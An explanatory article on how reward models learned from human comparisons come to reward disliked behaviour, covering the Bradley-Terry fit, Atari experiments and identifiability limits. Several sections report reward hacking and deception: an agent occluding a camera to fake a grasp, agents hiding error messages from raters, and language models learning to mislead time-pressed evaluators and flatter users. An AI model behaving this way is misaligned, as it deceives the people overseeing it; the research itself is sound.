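# How reward models trained on human preferences come to reward disliked behaviour, and how the errors show in learned reward curves

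## How a reward model is trained from human comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that gives behaviour a numerical score. Researchers train it on records of which of two behaviours a person preferred, then train a second system, such as a game-playing agent or a chatbot, to get high scores from it. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is a standard step in turning a language model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions.

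Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which is a number the agent receives as it acts. The training algorithm tries to increase the total. A video game provides a reward in its score, but most tasks don't. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. A person can recognise a good result, but it is unclear how to write that judgement as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough attempt often produces behaviour that scores well on the function but isn't what the person wanted.

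To solve this, they trained a network to learn the reward function from comparisons. The learned function is still an approximation, so a reward model can predict its raters' choices well and still give high reward to behaviour that people dislike. Most of the ways this happens result from details of how the model is fitted.

### What the raters see and record

The policy is the agent or language model being trained. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one episode, such as one game from start to finish. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips rather than whole trajectories.

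Raters comparing clips of Atari games first played the game for five minutes. Then, for each pair, they picked the clip in which "better things happen", judging only what the clip showed and not how the agent had got into its situation. They could also answer "tie" or "can't tell", and the experimenters discarded the pairs that nobody could judge. An answer took three to five seconds on average. The experimenters kept only a preference label from each remaining answer: the first clip is better, the second is better, or they are equal. The label doesn't include the rater's reasons or how strong the preference was.

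Comparisons carry less information than marks out of ten, but people give comparisons more reliably. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is better.

### From labels to rewards

The network takes in what the agent observes at one step (in some versions also the action) and outputs one number, the learned reward for that step. No rater ever supplies the correct number. The training procedure instead adds up the outputs over each clip and converts the two sums into a predicted probability that the rater prefers the first clip:

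$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}, \qquad R_i = \sum_{t \in \text{clip } i} \hat r(o_t, a_t)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward model, $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and action at step $t$, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the clip sums. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. In this model, the log-odds of preferring the first clip equal the difference $R_1 - R_2$. Chess ratings work the same way, in that a difference in rating points corresponds to a chance of winning.

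The fit then minimises the cross-entropy between predictions and labels, summed over all labelled pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\, \mu_1 \log \hat P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log \hat P(2 \succ 1) \,\right]$$

The pair $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ is $(1, 0)$ if the rater chose the first clip, $(0, 1)$ if the second, and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for a tie.

Suppose the rewards in the first clip sum to 1.2 and those in the second to 0.2. The difference is 1.0, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the rater prefers the first. If the rater does prefer it, the loss for this pair is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31, and the update moves the two sums further apart. If the rater picks the second clip, the loss is $-\log 0.27$, or 1.31, and the update moves the sums closer together, with a gradient nearly three times as large. If the rater calls a tie, the loss is 0.81; it would be lowest, at 0.69, if the sums were equal. The loss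 depends only on the sums, so different ways of dividing a clip's total reward among its steps give the same loss.

To correct for careless raters, Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random. This changes the 73% prediction to about 71% and caps every prediction at 95%. Without the correction, a single mistaken rating on an easy pair could produce a very large loss.

### Why the scale and the zero point are arbitrary

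Adding 0.5 to the learned reward of every step raises the total for each 25-step clip by 12.5. The difference between any two clips stays the same, and so do all the predictions and the loss. The comparisons therefore don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale. This is true only because the clips are of equal length. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons among fragments of every length, down to single steps and empty fragments, would determine the reward of every possible step, but nobody collects such data.

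The labels partly determine the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward changes the gap of 1.0 to 2.0, which raises the predicted probability that raters choose the better clip from 73% to 88%. The fitted scale therefore depends on how consistent the raters are, with rewards further apart if they almost always choose the better clip and closer together if they often make mistakes. Skalse and colleagues show that if raters' errors follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, their choices reveal how large one reward is relative to another. If raters never err, their choices reveal only the order, and every positive multiple of a reward fits equally well. Real raters don't match either assumption exactly.

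Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant also leaves the best policy unchanged, so experimenters choose whatever scale suits the training algorithm. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, regularly normalised the reward model's output to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05 over the labelled clips. They found the standard deviation by trial, because deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the size of rewards. After this normalisation, a negative learned reward means that the reward is below the average for the labelled clips, not that anyone disapproved.

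A constant added to the reward at every step can affect the policy in one case, when the agent can end the episode early. A positive constant gives it an incentive to prolong the episode, and a negative one gives it an incentive to end it. Both Atari teams hid the ends of episodes from the agent, mainly because an ending reveals information about the task. Hiding them also removed this incentive.

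### Training the policy on the learned reward

With a reward model in place, the rest is ordinary reinforcement learning, with $\hat r$ where the game score would have been. Christiano and colleagues ran the whole thing as a loop of three processes, all going at once:

1. The policy acts, and the learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the sum of predicted rewards.
2. Software picks pairs of clips from the resulting trajectories and sends them to a rater.
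3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to the comparisons gathered so far, and the new version goes back to the first process.

For its Atari experiments, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" collected 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained policy before the training loop began, then requested labels at a decreasing rate. New labels are needed throughout training because an improving policy reaches situations that earlier clips did not contain. Continued labelling also lets raters mark down behaviour that exploits errors in the learned reward.

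### How language models differ

For a language model, the trajectory is the prompt plus the model's whole answer, and raters compare complete answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method used for OpenAI's InstructGPT. A rater ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The reward model was a language model whose last layer had been replaced by one that outputs a single number for the prompt and answer together. The formula stays the same, except that this number replaces the sum over the clip. In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy receives a prompt, writes an answer and receives one reward, and then the episode ends. The team also subtracted a penalty at each token (a word or piece of a word) based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs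 have moved from the starting model's.

Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change the loss. An answer that scores 4 on one question is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another. Ouyang and colleagues fixed only the overall level of the scores, by shifting them so that answers written by their labelers averaged 0.

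This recipe is still the usual one. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) both describe a language model with a single-number output and the Bradley-Terry loss, and the guide gives sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. Nikulkov points out in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) that the loss uses only the output at the last token, which matters for any attempt to plot learned reward over the course of an answer. In the seven standard models he trained, the final output picked the preferred answer 84% to 94% of the time. The output halfway through did so 48% to 60% of the time (guessing would give 50%).

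### What "high reward for disliked behaviour" means

If only differences between scores carry meaning, a reward model is wrong when it scores behaviour that people dislike above behaviour they would have preferred, and the policy could have done either. For a language model, the alternatives are other answers to the same prompt. A high score alone is not an error, since a clip of bad play may score +3 because everything in that game scores above +2.

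A reward model can rank single events correctly but still rank totals wrongly. For example, people might value one rescued diver in a game as much as ten shot fish, while the reward model values the diver at only two fish. The model ranks the two events correctly, but a policy trained on it will leave the diver to go after three fish.

The same reasoning applies when a learned reward is compared with an outside standard, such as a game score. Ibarz and colleagues count the two as perfectly aligned if one is a linear function of the other, because a different scale or zero point is not an error.

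### What researchers check against

To find such errors, researchers need a standard other than the learned reward. They usually call it the true reward, though no available standard is as accurate as that name implies.

A game score is the most convenient measure of true reward. It gives an exact number at every step of every trajectory without extra work, so an experimenter can compare the curves of true and learned reward. But it measures what the game's designers chose to count. Ibarz and colleagues warn that the score "may or may not align" with the reward model's output. When people provide the labels, a mismatch can mean that they wanted something else. Such mismatches arise easily. For example, the benchmark's reward in Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot tasks penalised large torques, which raters could not see on video, so the team removed that penalty.

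A success test gives one result per episode or answer. For example, Nikulkov used mathematical solutions labelled only by whether the final answer is correct. The result of such a test is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show which step went wrong, and a correct answer passes even if the reasoning behind it is bad.

Open-ended writing has no score or test, and collecting many human labels is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which were used to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The gold model could then score anything that a policy produced. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used the same method in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with a gold model of 70 billion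 parameters labelling data for reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. This set-up precisely measures how far a reward model departs from the gold model, but not whether the gold model reflects what people want, a limit that Gao and colleagues state themselves. They add that reward models may be correlated with one another, and the results would not reveal a flaw shared by the gold model and a model trained on its labels.

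New human judgements are the closest measure of what people prefer, and Ouyang and colleagues made them their main metric, but they are noisy. Their training labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time, and labelers in a separate group agreed with one another 77% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons and with the larger reward model on 70%. A single disagreement between a reward model and a rater is therefore weak evidence of an error, and it takes many judgements to show one. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers could also misread what users wanted, because they had not written the users' prompts.

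### Nine Atari games

The experiments of Ibarz and colleagues are unusually good for studying errors in a learned reward, because the researchers had the true score throughout but never gave it to the policy. The games were Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Pong, Private Eye, Q\*bert and Seaquest. The team blacked out the score on the screen so that the reward model could not read it. The reward model took the four most recent greyscale frames as input and gave one number per step.

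Each clip was 25 steps long, about 1.7 seconds of play. A run on the full schedule used 6,800 labels, with 500 collected at the start and the rest at a decreasing rate over 50 million steps of training. Other runs used 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 labels. Even 6,800 pairs of clips cover at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of the agent's training. Training ran in 500 rounds of 100,000 steps. The reward model stayed fixed during each round, after which the program drew new clips at random, collected labels and refitted the model. In most runs the policy began by imitating a few recorded games by an expert tester, and some runs added automatic labels that ranked the expert's clips above the agent's.

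In most runs, a program labelled each pair of clips by comparing the game points earned in them, with a penalty for the end of a game in every game but Pong. In the others, human contractors with no background in reinforcement learning judged the clips, on either the full labelling schedule or half of it. With the program's labels, a poor score can come from the reward model failing to fit the labels or from the agent failing to maximise the learned reward. With human labels, it can also come from labelling mistakes or from a real difference between what the contractor wanted and what earns points in the game. To tell these last two apart, the team also trained on the program's labels with a known share deliberately wrong.

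## When human labels favour behaviour that people do not want

A reward model that fits its labels perfectly also reproduces their flaws. In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, labels from human contractors gave clearly worse results than labels computed from the game score in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, three of the nine games tested. Human labels did better only in Beamrider. The network and learning algorithm were the same in both cases, so the labels probably caused the difference, although the team had only one run per game with human labels.

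### Rewarding steps towards the goal

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a maze full of traps and rarely scores points. The contractors marked down clips in which the character died, which seems a sensible way to teach survival, though the game score subtracts nothing for a death. The agent learned a passive policy. Standing still avoids death, and when almost no clip contains any points, such labels mostly reward staying alive.

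In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The game restarts with an easy ball after a drop, so the learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball and then hit the easy one.

The contractors had instructions to judge only the visible outcome. But such short clips often show no real outcome, and a rater who still has to choose will tend to pick the clip that seems to be heading toward a good one. This rewards progress as well as the result, which researchers call reward shaping.

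Ibarz and colleagues had expected shaping to help in games that need a lot of exploration. When they examined the labels, they found that the contractor preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This produced what they call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. Suppose the learned reward is 1 for walking towards a ladder and 0 for walking away from it. An agent that paces back and forth receives 1 per lap indefinitely, while an agent that climbs the ladder stops receiving that reward. If the reward for walking away were −1, each lap would total 0 and the pit would disappear. This is an example of potential shaping, which adds the discounted change in some function of the state to each step's reward and leaves the best policy unchanged. Raters who compare short clips have no particular reason to penalise movement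 away from a goal as much as they reward movement towards it.

The contractors also made plain mistakes in 5% to 10% of their labels. In the runs with deliberately wrong labels, mistakes at these rates had little effect in most games but hurt performance badly in Montezuma's Revenge.

Random mistakes do less harm than a consistent preference for the wrong thing because they don't favour either side. If raters would choose the better clip 95% of the time and 10% of all labels are then flipped at random, the share falls to 86%. The fitted difference in reward shrinks from 2.9 to 1.8 but keeps its sign, so with enough labels the reward model still ranks the clips correctly. Montezuma's Revenge is probably so sensitive to mistakes because it gives too few informative labels to outweigh them. In most pairs neither clip contains any points, so the correct label is a tie. The training loss's allowance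 for mistakes was also rather small, because it assumed that one answer in ten is random and a random answer is wrong only half the time, which gives a mistake rate of 5%.

### When raters see only part of what happened

Raters can also judge carefully and still reward the wrong behaviour because they can't see the relevant part. Amodei, Christiano and Ray (2017) describe an early case in *Learning from human preferences*, a post on OpenAI's website. They were training a simulated robot hand to grasp an object while raters watched on video. The policy learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The raters approved, and the reward model learned to reward the appearance of grasping. The team dealt with this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

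In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed the general case of raters who see only some observations. A trajectory's true return, $G$, is its total true reward. A rater forms a belief about which trajectories could have produced the observations, and compares the expected returns under that belief, $G_{\text{obs}}$. They assume that raters choose by the Bradley-Terry rule, that a given trajectory always produces the same observations, and that labels are unlimited. The reward model then recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant, instead of $G$, so a policy trained on it maximises how good its behaviour looks to the rater.

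The two can differ in either direction, so Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error for each trajectory:

$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

They then compare the trained policy with the policy that is truly best, averaging over the trajectories each one produces, and define two kinds of failure:

- Deceptive inflation: the trained policy has a higher average $E^+$ than the best policy, and a higher average $G_{\text{obs}}$. It looks better, and raters overrate it more.
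- Overjustification: the trained policy has a lower average $E^-$ than the best policy, and a lower average $G$. Raters underrate it less, but it does the job less well.

The main theorem is that if the policy favoured by training is not truly best, and the truly best policy is not one that training favours, at least one of these failures must occur. By definition, $G_{\text{obs}} = G + E^+ - E^-$. The trained policy has a higher average $G_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower average $G$ than the truly best policy, so its average $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger. That requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

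Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, a co-author of the paper, explains that trial and error is enough to produce either behaviour. He compares deceptive inflation to a child who has to clean the house and sweeps the dirt under the furniture. He compares overjustification to the child repeatedly carrying the broom through the living room so that his parents can see he is working, even though the detour is a nuisance.

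In one software example, much depends on how raters interpret a log with no error message. An agent tries to install the CUDA package, and raters judge it from the log. The agent can suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves nothing in the log. Suppose a successful installation is worth 7, skipping it 0, a failure with an error message −5, and a failure without one −6, because the user has to find the fault alone. Suppose also that installation succeeds half the time. An attempt with normal logging is then worth 1 on average, and an attempt with hidden errors 0.5.

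Now suppose that raters who see nothing in the log think there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and otherwise assume that the agent skipped the step. They then value silence at −1.2. The attempt with hidden errors appears to be worth 2.9, compared with 1 for normal logging, so training will favour it. Training stops favouring hidden errors only when raters put the chance of a hidden failure above five in six.

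Training can also go wrong when raters are too suspicious. In another example from Lang and colleagues, a successful installation is silent by default, and the agent can choose a long, detailed log that the user would rather not read. If raters suspect that silence means the agent skipped the installation, training favours the long log. They checked both examples with simulated raters. The policy stopped hiding errors exactly where the theory predicted, and the logging example matched the prediction in all but four settings.

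One remedy is to account for the raters' beliefs when fitting the reward model. In four small tests, this produced the best policy three times, though the team attributed one of those successes to luck. The ordinary fit never produced the best policy. But some outcomes look identical to the rater. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no number of labels can determine the value of each case.

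### People judging answers under time pressure

A rater who could look something up but has no time is in much the same position. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained 7-billion-parameter language models on two tasks and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which.

For the first task, the policy read a question about a long passage, picked one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. The team trained it on two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of such arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The second task was programming, and the team had too few human judgements to train a reward model for it. A pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with two or three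 simple tests, so the team rewarded the policy when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

The 35 evaluators for the reading task had three minutes per question and could see the passage, which was about 5,000 tokens long. Ten students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Each task used 250 questions, and evaluators earned more for correct judgements. The figures below are from before and after training. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both times.

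| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before in any of the three cases. With the reward model trained on judgements of arguments, the evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. They did put in effort, using the full three minutes on the reading task and spending slightly longer on programs written after training than on those written before.

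After training, the policy's invented evidence was more convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. On one problem, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first one. The program written after training passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but all of the evaluator's. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the outputs did become more correct, and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

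These results now need a large qualification. In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major problems in the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* On the reading task, the reward model was trained without the passage, so it could not reward a correct answer over a plausible one. The policy received only the beginning of the passage, which wasn't enough to work out the answer in nearly nine cases out of ten. With the full text, a newer model and revised prompts, the policy learned to answer more than 70% of the questions correctly, and correctness rose with the learned reward. When the team cut the text again but kept the other changes, correctness stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The new model or prompts therefore explain part of the difference.

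Chandna and colleagues reran only the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model and didn't repeat the human evaluations. For programming, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short, but they didn't test a correction. The original team replied that they withheld the passage deliberately, because real raters can't check long documents either. On that interpretation, the experiment is a good demonstration of what happens when the source of the reward lacks the evidence, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary training leads to the same result. Chandna and colleagues accept the general danger and note that production systems trained on their users' feedback have already learned to mislead people.

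### When raters judge the decisions instead of the outcome

Even with a full view, people may not prefer the clip with the higher summed reward, contrary to what the Bradley-Terry fit assumes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car near a brick wall. In one clip, the car is speeding towards the wall but hasn't reached it. In the other, it escapes an almost certain crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because nothing has gone wrong yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

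Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible. Where chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[\sum_{t \in \text{clip}} r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the true reward at each step and $V^*(s)$ is the most reward that anyone could still collect from state $s$. Say a crash costs 50 and a scrape costs 1. The first car starts with nothing to lose and ends facing a certain crash, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 50) = 50. The second starts with a scrape already unavoidable, suffers it and ends safe, so its regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0.

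To see which rule people follow, the team showed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk clips of a delivery agent on a grid. The agent earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for running into a sheep and lost a small amount for each cell it crossed. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than summed reward did, and fitting reward models on the assumption that people choose by regret led to better policies. The regret model assumes that raters can recognise the best play, which is easier on a small grid than in an unfamiliar game.

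If people judge by regret and the reward model assumes they judge by summed reward, the fit still runs smoothly, but the network learns the optimal advantage of each step instead of its reward (*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, 2023). The optimal advantage is 0 for the best available action and negative for any worse one, by the amount of reward that the action loses. In Pong, even a brilliant shot would get 0 if it was the best shot to play. The learned reward would fall at mistakes but would not rise when the agent scores.

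An exact optimal advantage is nevertheless a safe reward to train on, because a policy can get the maximum total of 0 only by choosing the best action every time. In a task without chance, the optimal advantage is the true reward plus the change in $V^*$ from one state to the next, which is potential shaping. But a learned advantage has an arbitrary zero point, and if every value comes out slightly too high, the policy gains by never finishing. Knox and colleagues found that fits based on summed reward did catastrophically badly in grid worlds where episodes can end, until they added a correction.

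Judging only by outcomes can also mislead when chance is involved. Knox and colleagues compare a safe action worth 0 with a gamble that is equally likely to lose 10 or win a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11, but not if it is 9. A rater who looks only at results and never errs will rank the win first, the safe action second and the loss last in both cases. Because the labels are the same, a reward model can fit them perfectly and still favour the wrong choice.

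The difference between regret and summed reward matters little when raters compare whole answers from a language model. Both answers start from the same prompt and end the episode, so regret and summed reward predict the same choices.

### Pooling raters who disagree

Most reward models are trained on labels from many people, without information about who gave which label. Suppose 60% of raters mildly prefer answer X to answer Y, the other 40% strongly dislike X, and each rater votes for the answer they prefer. The fitted reward difference is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 in favour of X, and it would be the same if the minority disliked X only mildly.

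How consistently people choose reveals a little about the strength of their preferences, because they waver more when they care less. If a 60% majority chose X only 73% of the time and the minority never did, X would win just 44% of the labels and the fitted difference would be 0.25 in favour of Y. But once raters are nearly consistent, stronger preferences barely change the labels. If each side chose its favourite 95% of the time, the fitted difference would be 0.36 in favour of X. Making the minority's dislike of X ten times stronger could only remove its last few votes for X, so the fitted difference would still favour X by 0.28, even though X would be worse than Y by 10 when averaged over all raters on the Bradley-Terry scale. A similar problem arises with a single rater. Ibarz and colleagues point out that rewards of 10 and 11 produce the same label as rewards of 10 and 100.

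Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study this as hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input. Lang and colleagues describe it as the complement of their own problem, in which the rater lacks information rather than the learning algorithm. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted to labels with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the alternatives.

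A reward model's ranking of two answers can depend on a third. Suppose that 60% of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z, and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X then wins 60% of its comparisons with Y and 60% with Z. Y wins only 40% of its comparisons with X but all of those with Z, an average of 70%. The reward model therefore puts Y first if the data contain all three pairs equally often, but X first if the data leave out Z.

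Raters with different opinions can still share a preference for answers that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 15,000 comparisons from data that Anthropic had published for training helpful assistants. The researchers had GPT-4 describe how the answers differed on features such as truthfulness, tone and agreement with the user's views, then used logistic regression to find which features predicted the rater's choice. Agreement with the user was among the strongest predictors, though the effect was modest, as no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

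In that data, the raters were also the users who wrote the prompts. If people on opposite sides of a question each prefer to hear their own view, their preferences about the question cancel out when the labels are pooled. But they all prefer an assistant that agrees with the user, and a reward model can learn that from the pooled labels.

### Separating bad labels from a bad fit

Held-out accuracy can't reveal any of these problems, because the held-out comparisons come from the same raters as the training comparisons. A reward model that overvalues ball hits will correctly predict that the contractors prefer clips with ball hits.

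In the Atari experiments, the program's labels serve as a control. With them, the learned reward followed the game score reasonably well in most games, which largely rules out the network as the cause of the failures with human labels. In Pong and Breakout, deliberate mistakes at the contractors' rate did little harm, so carelessness doesn't explain the poor results with human labels. The likely cause is the preference for hitting the ball. In Montezuma's Revenge, the punishment of deaths and the mistakes both did harm, and Ibarz and colleagues don't estimate how much each contributed.

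Researchers can test whether raters saw too little by having someone with more time or fuller access label the same items again. If the new label differs from the original, the rater missed something. If the two labels agree but the reward model differs from them, the error came from fitting the model. Wen and colleagues could measure their evaluators' errors because several people working without a time limit had supplied the correct answers to the reading questions. The test can't be done when nobody can see what the rater missed, as with software that hides its own errors well.

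Regret is harder to detect because the summed-reward fit and the regret fit both add up one number per step. A sufficiently flexible network can therefore fit regret-based labels equally well under either interpretation, so a low loss doesn't show which quantity it has learned. Knox and colleagues could compare the two only because they had set the reward of every cell themselves.

Disagreement between raters is easy to distinguish from indecision if the records show who gave each label and some people judge the same pair twice. A 60–40 split can come from two groups with firm, opposing preferences or from one group that can't decide, and anonymous labels look the same in both cases. The agreement rate among InstructGPT's labelers doesn't show how much of their disagreement came from error rather than real differences in what they wanted.

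## Why comparing whole clips does not settle the reward of each step

A reward model can get single steps wrong even if every label is correct, meaning that the raters see everything, judge by summed reward and agree with one another. Each label applies to a whole clip, and the training loss depends only on the clips' totals. An error that leaves the totals unchanged, or changes them all by the same amount, does not change the loss.

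### A dropped cup

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robot learning, describes a robot that has to move a cup from a table to a shelf and drops it on the way. Suppose the steps have these rewards:

| Step | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts the cup | +1 | +0.5 |
| Drops it | −1 | +0.5 |
| Regrasps it | +1 | +0.5 |
| Places it on the shelf | +1 | +0.5 |
| Total | 2 | 2 |

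The totals match, but the learned reward for the drop has the wrong sign.

Now suppose that every labelled clip lasts four steps and contains exactly one drop. The clips can still differ in ways that matter to raters. In some, the robot might finish by setting the cup down beside the shelf, a step with a true reward of 0 and a learned reward of −0.5. These clips total 1 under both rewards. Both rewards therefore give a 73% probability that raters will prefer the successful attempt, and both have the same loss however many labels the raters supply. Held-out accuracy is also the same if the held-out clips have four steps and one drop too.

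The difference appears when a policy does something that no clip contained. If the robot drops and regrasps the cup ten times before placing it, the true total is still 2, but the learned total is 11 (22 steps at 0.5 each). Lifting and placing the cup without dropping it earns a learned total of only 1, so training on the learned reward would teach the robot to keep dropping the cup.

The error would show if raters also compared two short clips from the same recording, the first with the drop and the regrasp, and the second with the regrasp and the placement. The true rewards total 0 for the first clip and 2 for the second, so raters would choose the second 88% of the time. The reward model predicts 50% because its learned rewards total 1 for both clips.

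Without such a comparison, other parts of the training procedure determine which of the equally good fits the network learns, and it can be the wrong one. To prevent overfitting, Ibarz and colleagues added a penalty proportional to the square of each predicted reward. In the cup example, the squared true rewards sum to 4 and the squared learned rewards sum to 1, so this penalty would favour rewarding the drop.

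### How much data would be enough

Policies often combine pieces of behaviour that raters only saw separately. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. An agent starts at A or B, passes through C or D, and finishes at E or F. The recordings contain the routes A–C–E, A–D–F, B–D–E and B–D–F. The reward model gives the step from D to E a reward of 3 instead of 2, but this error doesn't contradict any label because B–D–E won both of its comparisons. An agent at A can then join the first step of A–D–F to the last step of B–D–E. The resulting route, A–D–E, has the highest learned total from A, although A–C–E has a higher true total.

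Tu and colleagues consider such errors common when a small set of labels must cover a much larger set of recorded trajectories. To address this, they make the policy imitate trajectories with high total learned reward early in training, and only gradually let it recombine them.

A more encouraging result comes from Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They study learning from a fixed set of recordings in which each label applies to a whole trajectory. If the true reward is among those the model can represent, along with some technical conditions, their algorithm finds a policy whose expected total falls short of the best policy's by at most about

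$$H^2 \sqrt{C/n}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of labelled trajectories, and $C$ measures how well the recordings cover what the best policy would do. More precisely, $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes some action in some situation and how often the recordings contain it. The bound holds for preference labels as well as for labels that give a noisy total. Compared with labels on every step, it costs one extra factor of $H$. For labels that give totals, they also prove that no algorithm can avoid this cost, even if every action has a predictable result. A task twice as long needs about 16 times as many trajectories for the same shortfall.

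Their algorithm judges each policy pessimistically, by unfavourable rewards that still fit the labels, so it doesn't have to find the correct reward for each step. In the cup example, a reward of −4 for the drop and +2 for each of the other three steps also totals 2. The policy with ten drops scores −16 under that reward, so a pessimistic algorithm would reject it. The usual procedure instead takes one reward function that fits well and maximises it.

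Whole-trajectory labels can also carry very little information. Ren and Xie show that if an attempt counts only when every stage succeeds, and the label records only whether it did, learning may take on the order of $2^H$ trajectories for $H$ stages, even with good coverage. For 20 stages, that is about a million trajectories.

### A constant added to every step

Adding the same constant to the reward of every step does not change the difference in total reward between two clips of equal length. Suppose an agent in a maze gets a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the exit. All two-step clips from inside the maze total −2, so raters who judge by summed reward call every pair a tie. Rewards of −1, 0 and +1 per step fit these labels equally well. With −1 per step, the agent takes the shortest route out. With 0 it has no reason to leave, and with +1 it gets the most reward by staying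 inside forever.

Knox and colleagues, who open their paper with a similar task, prove the general point. When trajectories of different lengths are possible, even unlimited comparisons based on summed reward may not identify a reward function with the right best policy. (Raters who judge by regret would prefer the clip that heads for the exit.)

Normalising the rewards doesn't solve this. Shifting their mean to 0, as Ibarz and colleagues did, is only one of many possible choices of constant. In the maze, it would set the reward of every step to 0 and remove the incentive to hurry. A better solution is to include clips that continue past the end of an episode, with the reward of every later step fixed at 0. A two-step clip in which the agent leaves after one step then has a true total of −1, against −2 for a clip in which it stays inside. A reward model that gives +1 per step would score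 them 1 and 2 and so predict the wrong choice.

The constant is harmless for a language model that receives a single reward per answer, because a longer answer doesn't collect it more often.

### Differences in size

A label doesn't record how much better one clip is than the other. Ibarz and colleagues note that a reward model can distinguish a lead of 1 point from a lead of 90 only if it happens to get comparisons with intermediate rewards. Suppose that shooting a fish earns 10 points and rescuing a diver earns 100. If a person prefers a clip with one rescue to a clip where five fish are shot, the rescue must be worth more than five fish, but the clips may be too short to ever include five fish.

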